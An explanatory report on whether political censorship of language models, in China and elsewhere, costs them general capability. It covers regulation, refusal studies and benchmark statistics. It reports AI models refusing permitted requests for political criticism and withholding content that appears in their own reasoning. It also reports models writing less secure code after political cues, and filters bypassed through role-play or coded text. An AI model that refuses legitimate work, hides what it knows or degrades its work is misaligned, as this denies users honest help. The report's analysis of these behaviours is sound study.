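# Does suppressing political content make language models less capable? The evidence on the trade-off

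## How political content is suppressed and how capability is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developers often want it to avoid certain political subjects. In China these include the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the status of Taiwan. Elsewhere, a company may not want its chatbot to attack a named head of state or tell users whom to support. Suppression means any measure that stops a model from producing certain content, whether or not it also removes the knowledge from the model.

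A language model uses one shared set of numbers, its weights, for everything it does, so changing them to suppress political content may also affect its performance on other subjects. The change may instead harm only its answers on politics, or cause no harm that tests can detect. Researchers usually measure general capability, which is performance on tasks unrelated to politics, such as mathematics, coding, reasoning and broad knowledge.

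### The stages of training and the points of suppression

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large corpus and picks up most of its knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model in smaller rounds to shape how it behaves. They first show it examples of instructions with good answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward the answers they prefer. During fine-tuning, the model also learns to refuse, replying that it cannot help with a request. Because refusal is a trained behaviour, it is weak evidence that the model lacks the answer.

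Political content can be lost at four points, the earliest of which is the training corpus. Developers can remove text from the corpus before pretraining, using keyword lists or classifiers (small models that sort text into categories). Text can also be missing, without any developer intending it, because of state censorship or writers' self-censorship. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) calls the effect on a model "censorship bias". A model trained on the text that remains may be less likely to reflect views that the state routinely prohibits.

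Fine-tuning is the second point. The developer leaves the knowledge wholly or mostly in place and trains the model to decline or to give an approved answer. This behavior is stored in the weights, so copies of the model have it too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this is true of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because its evasions on political questions persist across languages and appear in smaller models trained on R1's outputs, which a filter on DeepSeek's website could not cause. Unlearning, the third point, is further training or weight editing that is meant to remove specific knowledge from a finished model.

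The fourth point is outside the model, where a separate program reads the user's question or the model's answer and blocks content it recognises as sensitive. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested for such filters in five chat services (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen). Each service was given 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese during one week of March 2025. The study found blocking when the question arrived, when the service searched the web, and when the answer came out. The services blocked questions very consistently from one run to the next, but answers much less consistently. In some cases, an error message replaced an answer that the service had already partly or fully produced.

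The model wrote those withdrawn answers, and a separate program removed them. A filter does not change the model's weights, so it cannot lower the model's underlying ability, though a clumsy one makes the service worse by blocking harmless questions. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can run it elsewhere without the company's filter. If suppression does damage a model, the damage has to come through the training corpus, fine-tuning or unlearning.

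### China's rules

China is the clearest case of suppression required by law. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and prohibits, among other things, content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it and correct the model through further training. Under Article 17, services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and make an official filing. The Measures exempt companies and universities that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*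 (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration by November 2025.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) introduced numerical thresholds, which the Measures lack. This technical document (TC260-003) came from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that has been in force since 1 November 2025. Both documents have the same main thresholds and list the same 31 risks. Eight of the risks are violations of socialist core values and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest concern commercial violations, the rights of individuals, and accuracy and reliability in sensitive services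 such as medicine.

| What the provider checks | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Illegal or "unhealthy" content in a data source | No use of the source above 5% |
| Training data, manual sample of at least 4,000 items | At least 96% free of such content |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates |
| Test questions covering all 31 risks | At least 2,000, with monthly updates |
| Model's answers to at least 1,000 of those questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
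| Separate bank of 500 or more questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refusals |
| Separate bank of 500 or more questions the model should answer | At most 5% refusals |

Some of these figures are more binding than others. In the 2025 standard, the 90% pass mark, the 5% limit on data sources and the requirement to filter all training data are in the main text, while the size of the keyword list, the question banks and the two refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". The 2024 document also phrases the list sizes as recommendations and the pass marks as requirements.

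The 5% limit on wrongful refusals applies to a separate bank of questions from the 2,000 risk questions, although CEIAS and others conflate the two. This bank has to cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", as well as topics such as gender and health, so a model that refuses every question about Chinese politics would fail. The rules therefore push developers towards models that answer political questions within approved limits, a behaviour that is harder to train and harder to detect than flat refusal. But as CEIAS points out, providers most likely write these questions themselves, so a model can pass while still refusing many harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones.

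The definition of "model-generated content" in the two documents matters more for capability than any of the numbers. The 90% mark applies to this content, which is the model's output before any other processing. On that reading, a provider cannot reach the mark with an outside filter alone and has to change the model. The 2025 standard lists ways to do this, including fine-tuning on specially labelled safety data, and also requires providers to screen what users type. A model from a registered Chinese service has therefore probably gone through corpus filtering and fine-tuning, and also runs behind a filter. If such a model scores badly on a test, it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether any of these measures was responsible, or which one. The regulators do not investigate this either. In both documents they ask providers to improve accuracy and helpfulness, but they set no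 score for either.

### Suppression outside China

Models from other countries also decline political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. It gave each model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported. Of 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals. The average is low because most of the names are uncontroversial. In a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study, Chinese models refused 30 to 60% of questions chosen for their sensitivity.

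How refusals vary by subject and language is more informative than the average refusal rate. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and both had very high refusal rates for questions in Russian. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about Chinese figures than about others. With default safety filters, Google's Gemini refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

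Noels and colleagues also sorted refusals by their likely source. They reasoned that error messages and identical stock replies to many different questions probably come from a filter around the model, while refusals in varied, natural wording probably come from fine-tuning. All 14 models gave some naturally worded refusals. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned error messages, and only GigaChat, YandexGPT and, rarely, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan gave stock replies. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because some naturally worded refusals state that the model has no information about the person.

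Noels and colleagues call refusals hard censorship and silent omissions soft censorship. They count an omission when a model leaves out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mention. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often omitted such points. The omission measure is less reliable than the refusal measure. The panel was mostly Western, which may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models, and the models with high omission rates also wrote shorter answers. In the analysis of crimes, only 9 of the 57 figures born in China had an accusation that met the 80% threshold.

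*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested how often models refuse requests to criticise governments. In March 2026, the Board queried ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI about five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused to write a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The queries were in English and came from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

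The averages conceal large differences between models:

- Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30% of those about restrictive ones.
- Gemini 3 Pro went from 1% to 30%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 16% to 59%.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused at nearly the same rate for both, 23% and 24%.
- Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing.

The models showed no such gap when asked for a political opinion, refusing 41% of requests for both groups. The Oversight Board had switched off the cloud hosts' optional safety filters, so these refusals very probably came from the models themselves. The Board lists biases in the training data, side effects of fine-tuning and deliberate restriction as possible causes, and says its test cannot separate them. Some refusals cited the risk to protesters, which may be caution rather than deference to a government.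 Whatever caused the refusals probably affected the weights of both Western and Chinese models, which matters more for capability than the cause itself. Neither study measured whether the models that refuse more are worse at other tasks.

### Three kinds of cost

People who argue about whether censorship makes models "dumber" often mean different things by the word. One possible meaning is that a model loses general capability, becoming worse at mathematics or programming because its developer suppressed political content.

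An in-domain loss is narrower and means that the model gives worse answers on the suppressed subject itself. Suppression is meant to cause some such loss, but it is an open question whether a model never learned the facts or learned them and withholds them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found signs of withholding in DeepSeek. Only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics drew an error message or an empty reply, but in many of the remaining cases the final answer left out material that appeared in the model's visible reasoning.

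Spillover occurs when suppression worsens or alters answers on subjects it was not aimed at. For example, in April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 started with Australia, then shifted to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. About a third of Kimi's answers on sensitive topics, and about a quarter of DeepSeek V3.2's, shifted to official Chinese messaging, whatever the country's relations with China. On the ten worst-affected topics, the average share of such answers across the four models was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin. The models answered questions about food or geography normally, except when the questions concerned Taiwan.

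The experiment shows that a model can fail on questions about Australian foreign policy without any sign that it has become worse at algebra. But the evidence is limited because each model answered each question only once per language, another language model scored the answers, and the questions went through OpenRouter, an intermediary whose hosts may add their own instructions.

In-domain losses and declines in general capability need separate tests, because a single score can mix them up. Suppose 100 of the 14,000 questions on a general-knowledge exam touch on a suppressed subject. A model that refuses all 100, and would otherwise have answered them correctly, loses about 0.7 percentage points. This loss is entirely in-domain, though it looks like a small decline in general capability. Telling the two apart requires checking which questions the model got wrong.

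### How small a loss a benchmark can detect

Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is an estimate, because the questions are a sample of all those that the test could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. If a model answers a share p of questions correctly and each answer counts as 1 or 0, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent questions divides that variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

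SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, has about 14,000 questions, so a score of 85% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, has 30 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the score, which is about 0.6 points for MMLU and 14 points for the AIME.

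Both models' scores contain error, so if the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score. A gap then has to exceed about 0.8 points on the large exam, and about 20 points on the small one, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If a developer suppresses a topic and sees no significant change on 30 competition problems, that result is almost no evidence against a loss of two or three points.

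The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is false for reading tests, where many questions share one passage. On one such benchmark, Miller found that the true standard error was three times as large as the formula gives.

A model's answers vary from run to run, which can change its score considerably on a small test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sampling of answers. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. On AIME, which has 30 problems, one extra correct answer is worth 3.3 points. Averaging over many runs removes this noise but not the noise from the choice of questions, since a different set of 30 problems might have suited the model better or worse.

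Miller's formula for K answers per question keeps the two sources apart. Write V for the variance that comes from some questions being harder than others, and S for the average variance of the answers to a single question:

Variance of the score = (V + S/K) / n

Collecting more answers per problem shrinks S/K towards zero but leaves V/n unchanged, because the number of problems stays the same. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, S is twice V, so even unlimited answers per problem would cut the standard error by only about 42%.

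A better remedy is to give both models the same questions and analyse the difference question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, and pairing cancels out this shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows the gain on HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. With pairing and averaging over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. Wang expects still larger gains in experiments on very similar models, and a model before and after suppression is such a pair.

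Before running a test, researchers can also calculate the smallest difference it would reliably detect. In a hypothetical example from Miller, with 198 questions and two models whose scores are partly correlated across questions, a paired comparison with one answer per question has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, the detectable difference falls to 7.5 points. By the same formula, collecting more answers per question would never lower it below about 6.6 points, so detecting a smaller loss requires more questions.

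*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which makes chance differences look real. The absence of a significant difference, in turn, doesn't prove that suppression left capability unharmed. To support that conclusion, researchers have to choose in advance a loss small enough to ignore, such as one percentage point, and show that the whole confidence interval around the measured difference stays within that margin. On a 30-question test with one answer per question, a single changed answer moves the score by about 3.3 points, more than three times that margin.

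## Three positions on the cost of suppression

Some people hold that suppressing political content damages the whole model. Others think that narrow suppression does almost no damage, and a third group thinks that the damage appears only under certain conditions. Most of those who argue in public are business leaders, journalists and China analysts rather than people who measure models, so their claims need to be restated in measurable terms before an experiment can test them.

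### Damage to the whole model

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the chatbot Grok, is the best-known advocate of the view that political constraints harm a model generally. In a 2025 post, reported in International Business Times' *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk For 'Exaggerated' Comments*, he called xAI "the only major AI company with an absolute focus on truth". In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an AI needs premises that are as close to true as possible and do not contradict one another, and conclusions that follow from them. He described political correctness as making an AI say things it does not believe. He thinks that "programming it to lie or have axioms that are incompatible" could make it "go insane and do terrible things". His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to take the astronauts to a monolith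 but keep the monolith's nature secret from them. HAL concludes that it must deliver them dead.

HAL becomes murderous but no less able, so the example concerns conduct rather than capability. Musk's claim about capability is that an AI must be "rigorously truth-seeking" to discover new physics or invent working technology, because a rocket with a design error blows up. For political suppression to have this effect, training a model to deny one thing would have to teach it something more general, which could happen. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a few thousand approved answers about Tiananmen and Taiwan. Those answers fit a narrow rule, such as giving the official account of those two subjects, as well as they fit a broad one, such as preferring what the authorities want to hear over what the evidence supports. A model that learned the broad rule might also misreport a failed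 experiment or a bug in a program. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do learn it.

Patel objected that Soviet physicists and scientists in Nazi Germany made real discoveries, so it seems possible to seek the truth in physics alone. Musk replied that those physicists must have sought the truth in their work, and that being stuck in a system "doesn't mean you believe in that system". Musk concedes a good deal here, because if a physicist can repeat the official line in public and still reason soundly in the laboratory, a model that has learned a fact but doesn't state it might also reason soundly about everything else. Patel was worried about whether such a model would be safe, but the point applies to its capability too. Patel also said that most training compute goes into solving problems and little into politics.

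In July 2025, according to PolitiFact, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then made antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The episode also complicates Musk's equation of political incorrectness with truth, because lifting a political restraint did not by itself make the model more accurate. It is weak evidence about capability, however, because changing a system prompt does not change the model's weights.

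Another argument for general damage is that censorship removes text from the training corpus that a model could have used on other subjects. The supply of Chinese text has shrunk. According to HotAir's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025), the share of the world's websites that use Chinese fell from 4.3% in 2013 to 1.3%. China's Supreme People's Court released 23 million rulings online in 2020 and 3 million in 2023, and the government has similarly restricted public health data. A model trained without the missing rulings has fewer examples of legal reasoning in Chinese to learn from, which could weaken its answer to an ordinary question about a lease.

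The court rulings are the better evidence here. A language's share of all websites can fall because other languages grew or because its speakers moved to apps, and HotAir itself reports that Tencent and ByteDance keep their data from other developers for commercial reasons. Comparing countries may not reveal the loss either, because pages that disappear from the Chinese web are also lost to American developers, and Chinese developers can train on English text. Any damage may therefore be to how well models from all countries handle Chinese, more than to Chinese models in particular.

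In August 2026, the policy site East Asia Forum published an article on China's "stability tax", its term for the way political control holds back open-ended work. According to *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS, the article contrasts generative AI with the electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels at which China excels. Unlike those products, it argues, generative AI is "an inherently social technology" whose value lies in open-ended language, which the Chinese government wants to control. The article concludes that this control unavoidably hinders the country's ambitions in advanced AI.

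The evidence in the article mostly concerns politics and trust. DeepSeek's R1 refused or deflected about 85% of prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, yet it beat Western competitors at mathematics and coding, which is evidence against censorship damaging its general capabilities. Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems. Estimated downloads of its app fell from 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026, a drop of almost 60% at an annual rate, though people may have left for better or better-known chatbots. The article makes a reasonable case that censorship drives customers away from Chinese companies, but it gives no evidence that censorship made R1 worse at reasoning.

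Some versions of the argument are about the people who build models. Probe International's *Innovation under ideological control* (2026) describes AI as a technology that "thrives on open debate" and suggests that the contest between China and the United States could depend on political culture. When R1 appeared, Sun and Zhang's *DeepSeek's success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies* (2025) asked whether a Chinese AI tool could be truly competitive without a solution to censorship. Chinese officials seem to expect some cost too. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) describes them as trying to regulate what chatbots can say while leaving room for innovation, at a time when they removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months. But a cautious research culture or a heavy load of compliance work would slow a company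 down in ways that comparing one model before and after suppression would not detect.

### Almost no cost

The first argument that suppression has a negligible effect on capability comes from the record of Chinese companies. In *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (ChinaFile, 2026), the reporter Wenhao Ma recounts the Chinese technology company Baidu's unsuccessful 2023 presentation of its Ernie Bot, which used pre-recorded demonstrations. Observers of Chinese technology quickly called censorship an obstacle "almost guaranteed to hinder its capability". Tests in the following months confirmed that Ernie avoided sensitive subjects. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have nevertheless since built models that compete on the world market.

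Events since then have strengthened Ma's point. In July, the China researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) wrote in *The Global Danger of China's State-Controlled AI Models* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had intensified concerns that Chinese companies were closing the gap with the leading American laboratories. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reported that Chinese models accounted for more than half of global token use in February 2026 (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). This is compatible with the falling downloads in the East Asia Forum article because the two figures describe different users. Developers who run models in bulk like the Chinese ones, while most consumers outside China prefer American apps. Jamestown attributes part of the Chinese models' appeal to their low cost, so their popularity is only a rough guide to their capability.

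Suppression might reduce capability so little because the suppressed subjects are a very small part of what a model learns. There is no good count of the text that censorship has removed, but *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* counts the text that the state has put in. The paper compares the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus of web pages, with two collections of state-coordinated text, one of scripted news articles and one from the Communist Party's study app. Based on overlapping runs of five words, 1.64% of the documents, or 3.1 million, matched closely enough to count. That is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia, but more than 98% of the documents showed no such match.

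Developers also report that adding or removing suppression barely changes a model's scores. In September 2025, Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported on DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that Huawei helped develop with stronger suppression. Huawei said the model was "nearly 100% successful" at blocking common harmful content, including politically sensitive content, and that its performance was less than 1% below the original's. The American company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to answer censored questions, and *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that it did so "without degrading its overall performance".

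Companies have an interest in such results, and an average that falls by less than 1% could still contain a large loss on a small subject. The Standard also reported that, by Huawei's own figures, the success rate dropped to 40% when testers disguised their requests with role-play, invented scenarios or coded text. The training may therefore have had little effect on overall performance because it was shallow, changing how R1 responds to plainly worded questions without removing the underlying knowledge. A developer who wanted the model to withstand disguised questions might have to change more of it and accept a larger loss of capability.

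DeepSeek's own releases support the same conclusion as Huawei's report, with similar uncertainty. The China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media and propaganda, cited data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai in noting that R1-0528, an update to R1, was the most strictly controlled version DeepSeek had released. The company tightened political control while making products that competed globally. But an update changes many things, and improvements elsewhere in the training could have offset a loss in capability from the stricter controls.

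Before R1 appeared, Marianne Lu, a Stanford undergraduate, argued in the South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown* that the effect of suppression on capability matters less than it seems, because censorship constrains only public chatbots. She gave the example of Huawei's Pangu Mine Model, which checks camera images of the ropes on mine cars and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. China's rules on generative AI do not cover such a system, and its work does not involve politics. Lu expected shortages of advanced chips and top researchers to hold China back more than censorship would. Her argument shows that much valuable AI may escape suppression, but not that a suppressed model is unharmed. It is also weaker when a company builds its industrial tool on a general model that it has already fine-tuned for the public.

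### A conditional cost

The middle position is that suppression does harm in particular places, and that this harm doesn't show in average scores. It may appear in answers about politics, in answers on related subjects such as history or foreign policy, or on any task when the prompt contains a political cue. CEIAS found an example in a related subject, where Kimi's answers about Australia drifted towards the Chinese Communist Party. The main example involving cues comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects that are sensitive in China.

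An average score can easily hide this. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand contains a political cue, and that the cue cuts a model's accuracy from 80% to 40%. The model is then half as accurate for anyone whose prompts contain such a cue, such as a programmer at a Tibetan charity, but its overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 percentage points. That is about a twentieth of the smallest gap between two independent scores that an exam as large as MMLU can reliably detect.

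Another article by the China Media Project (2025) explains why counting refusals may also miss the harm done by suppression. Removing or withholding information, which the article calls "red-pen censorship", is only one part of what the Chinese leadership terms "public opinion guidance". Guidance also covers subjects that people in China may discuss but on which the government tightly controls the information. The model readily answers questions on these subjects and repeats the official account, so a tester who asks only about forbidden subjects will not detect the guidance. The article found that an "uncensored" version of a DeepSeek model still produced Party propaganda. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, likewise says that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the guidance.

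Censorship may not always be so persistent. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and that the new model did not inherit the censorship. The two reports are compatible, because building a separate model from selected outputs leaves less to undo than editing the original. "Removing censorship" can therefore describe quite different operations.

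Political slant can also enter a model through its training data, without any censorship by the company. In *Nature*, Waight and colleagues (2026) argue that model outputs reflect the "political power embedded in the media environments" that supply this data. They believe that this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. The distribution of state-coordinated text in the CulturaX corpus fits their argument. Such text is rare in the corpus as a whole, but *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* found it in up to 24% of documents with keywords about Party plenums, the meetings of the Central Committee. A model trained on this corpus is therefore more likely to give slanted answers about such political subjects than about mathematics.

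American models are trained on the same web as Chinese models. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. American models are therefore an imperfect control group, since comparing Chinese models with them would miss any effect that both share. A favourable answer may also still be true, so researchers need questions with checkable answers before they can count slant as a loss of capability. Much of the evidence on guidance instead measures tone or agreement with official positions.

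The conditional view's weakness is that it can fit almost any result. If general scores hold steady, its defenders can always say that the harm is in a subject nobody has tested yet. The view is testable only if researchers specify, before they run the test, which subjects or cues they expect to be affected and what result would count as no effect.

### What each position predicts

Five kinds of test bear on the dispute. Researchers can compare censored models with uncensored ones, or test one model before and after fine-tuning it to avoid a subject. They can pretrain two models on the same corpus, but remove the relevant text for one of them. They can also make a trained model unlearn a subject, or remove the censorship from a censored model. The predictions in the table are inferred from the arguments above, because proponents seldom state what results they expect.

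| Test | If suppression damages the whole model | If narrow suppression is almost free | If the cost is conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Censored models trail in mathematics, coding and science as well as politics | Any gap in general scores comes from chips, data or talent | Scores are level on general tests and lower on politics and related subjects |
| Fine-tuning | General scores fall, and fall further as the developer adds subjects; errors or false statements spread | General scores stay within a small margin chosen in advance | General scores hold, but answers worsen on related subjects or after a political cue |
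| Data filtering | The filtered model is worse at unrelated tasks | The filtered model lacks the subject and little else | The filtered model also loses what depended on the missing text, such as parts of modern history |
| Unlearning | Unrelated knowledge goes along with the target | Only the target goes | Closely related knowledge goes and distant knowledge stays |
| Removing censorship | General scores rise | General scores do not change | General scores do not change, but political answers and answers to cued prompts improve |

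General benchmark scores alone cannot distinguish between the last two columns. If a developer fine-tunes a model and its scores on the usual mathematics and coding benchmarks don't change, that is evidence against damage to the whole model, provided the benchmarks were large enough to detect it. It doesn't rule out narrower damage, because those benchmarks don't include questions about Chinese history or programming tasks that mention Taiwan.

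The tests also address different arguments for general damage. Removing censorship is a fair test of Musk's argument, because if training a model to give approved answers had corrupted its reasoning, undoing that training should repair at least some of the damage. But removing censorship cannot supply court rulings that were missing from the model's training data, so unchanged scores would not refute the argument from lost knowledge. Only data filtering tests that argument directly, and it is expensive because it requires pretraining a model twice.

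Any further training can reduce a model's general capability, which makes fine-tuning results harder to interpret. Researchers call this effect the alignment tax when the training teaches rules or values. If scores drop after a developer fine-tunes a model to avoid discussing Tiananmen, the model should be compared with a copy that received the same amount of training on something harmless. Otherwise, the extra training itself might have caused the drop, regardless of its political content.

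### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about how models store what they learn and how broadly they generalise from it. If the weights that handle the Tiananmen protests also handle labour history, constitutional law and the dating of photographs, removing one subject will disturb the others. If the weights are largely separate, a developer can remove the protests without affecting the rest. Musk's position also requires that models learn a broad rule from approved answers, while the claim of negligible cost requires that they learn a narrow one. The conditional view requires a rule that is narrow most of the time but that certain words or neighbouring subjects can trigger.

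People also disagree about how narrow political suppression is in practice. Someone can accept that training a model to avoid ten named events wouldn't make it less capable, and still expect Chinese practice to do so. China's technical standard covers far more than ten events, and a keyword filter can remove harmless pages along with forbidden ones. Writers who censor themselves avoid an even wider range of material.

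People can also agree on every measurement and still disagree about how much capability suppression removes, because they define general capability differently. An evasive answer on the Cultural Revolution doesn't matter to a company that wants a model to write software, but a newspaper or a foreign ministry needs sound answers on such subjects. The East Asia Forum article emphasizes open-ended language and treats political discussion as part of what makes the technology valuable, while developers who report unchanged scores leave political discussion out of the average.

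Finally, the success of Chinese models shows that any loss of capability from suppression is small enough for good engineering to outweigh. It doesn't rule out a loss, because a model near the top of the rankings might have ranked higher without suppression. Testing this would require a version of Kimi K3 made with the same chips, engineers and training budget but without the political controls, which Moonshot AI has not released.

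## How censored models perform, on general tests and on politics

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that American companies built every record-setting model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

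Estimates for 2026 are similar. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. But the record usually rises 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months, so Epoch's figures support two different estimates of the lag. One reason is that companies release models at irregular intervals. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the lag depends on whether one counts back to the American model just above the Chinese one, to the one just below it, or to a trend line.

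The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, makes its own estimates with a method from educational testing. It gives each model i a single capability level θ and each task j a difficulty δ, then fits both to the results:

Probability that model i solves task j = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The lag was only about two months on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report.

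In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated a newer Chinese model as equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The scores below are percentages from that assessment. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that was not generally available.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
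| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiads) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The table helps explain why some reports describe a much smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. These figures measure the gap in performance rather than time, and that gap varies with the test. It almost disappears on a mathematics test that every leading model has nearly solved, but on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, the Chinese models score little more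 than half as much as the American ones.

The size of the gap in cybersecurity is also disputed. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on such tasks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued in November that a six-month lag could no longer be assumed. It cited an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. A week later, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under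 threat as models may fall behind* that the overall lag could grow to nine months.

### Why the gap does not measure the cost of censorship

These results rule out the most extreme claim, that a heavily censored model cannot be highly capable. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own servers, so the tests did not pass through any company filter. The weights still contained any political fine-tuning the developers had done, and the models solved more than 95% of the competition mathematics problems.

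The remaining lag is the most that censorship could have reduced performance only if every other difference between the two countries' developers also holds the Chinese ones back. Some clearly do. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese companies have also chosen leaner designs, which Bloomberg Intelligence thinks may sacrifice some performance. They draw on different data and a different pool of researchers.

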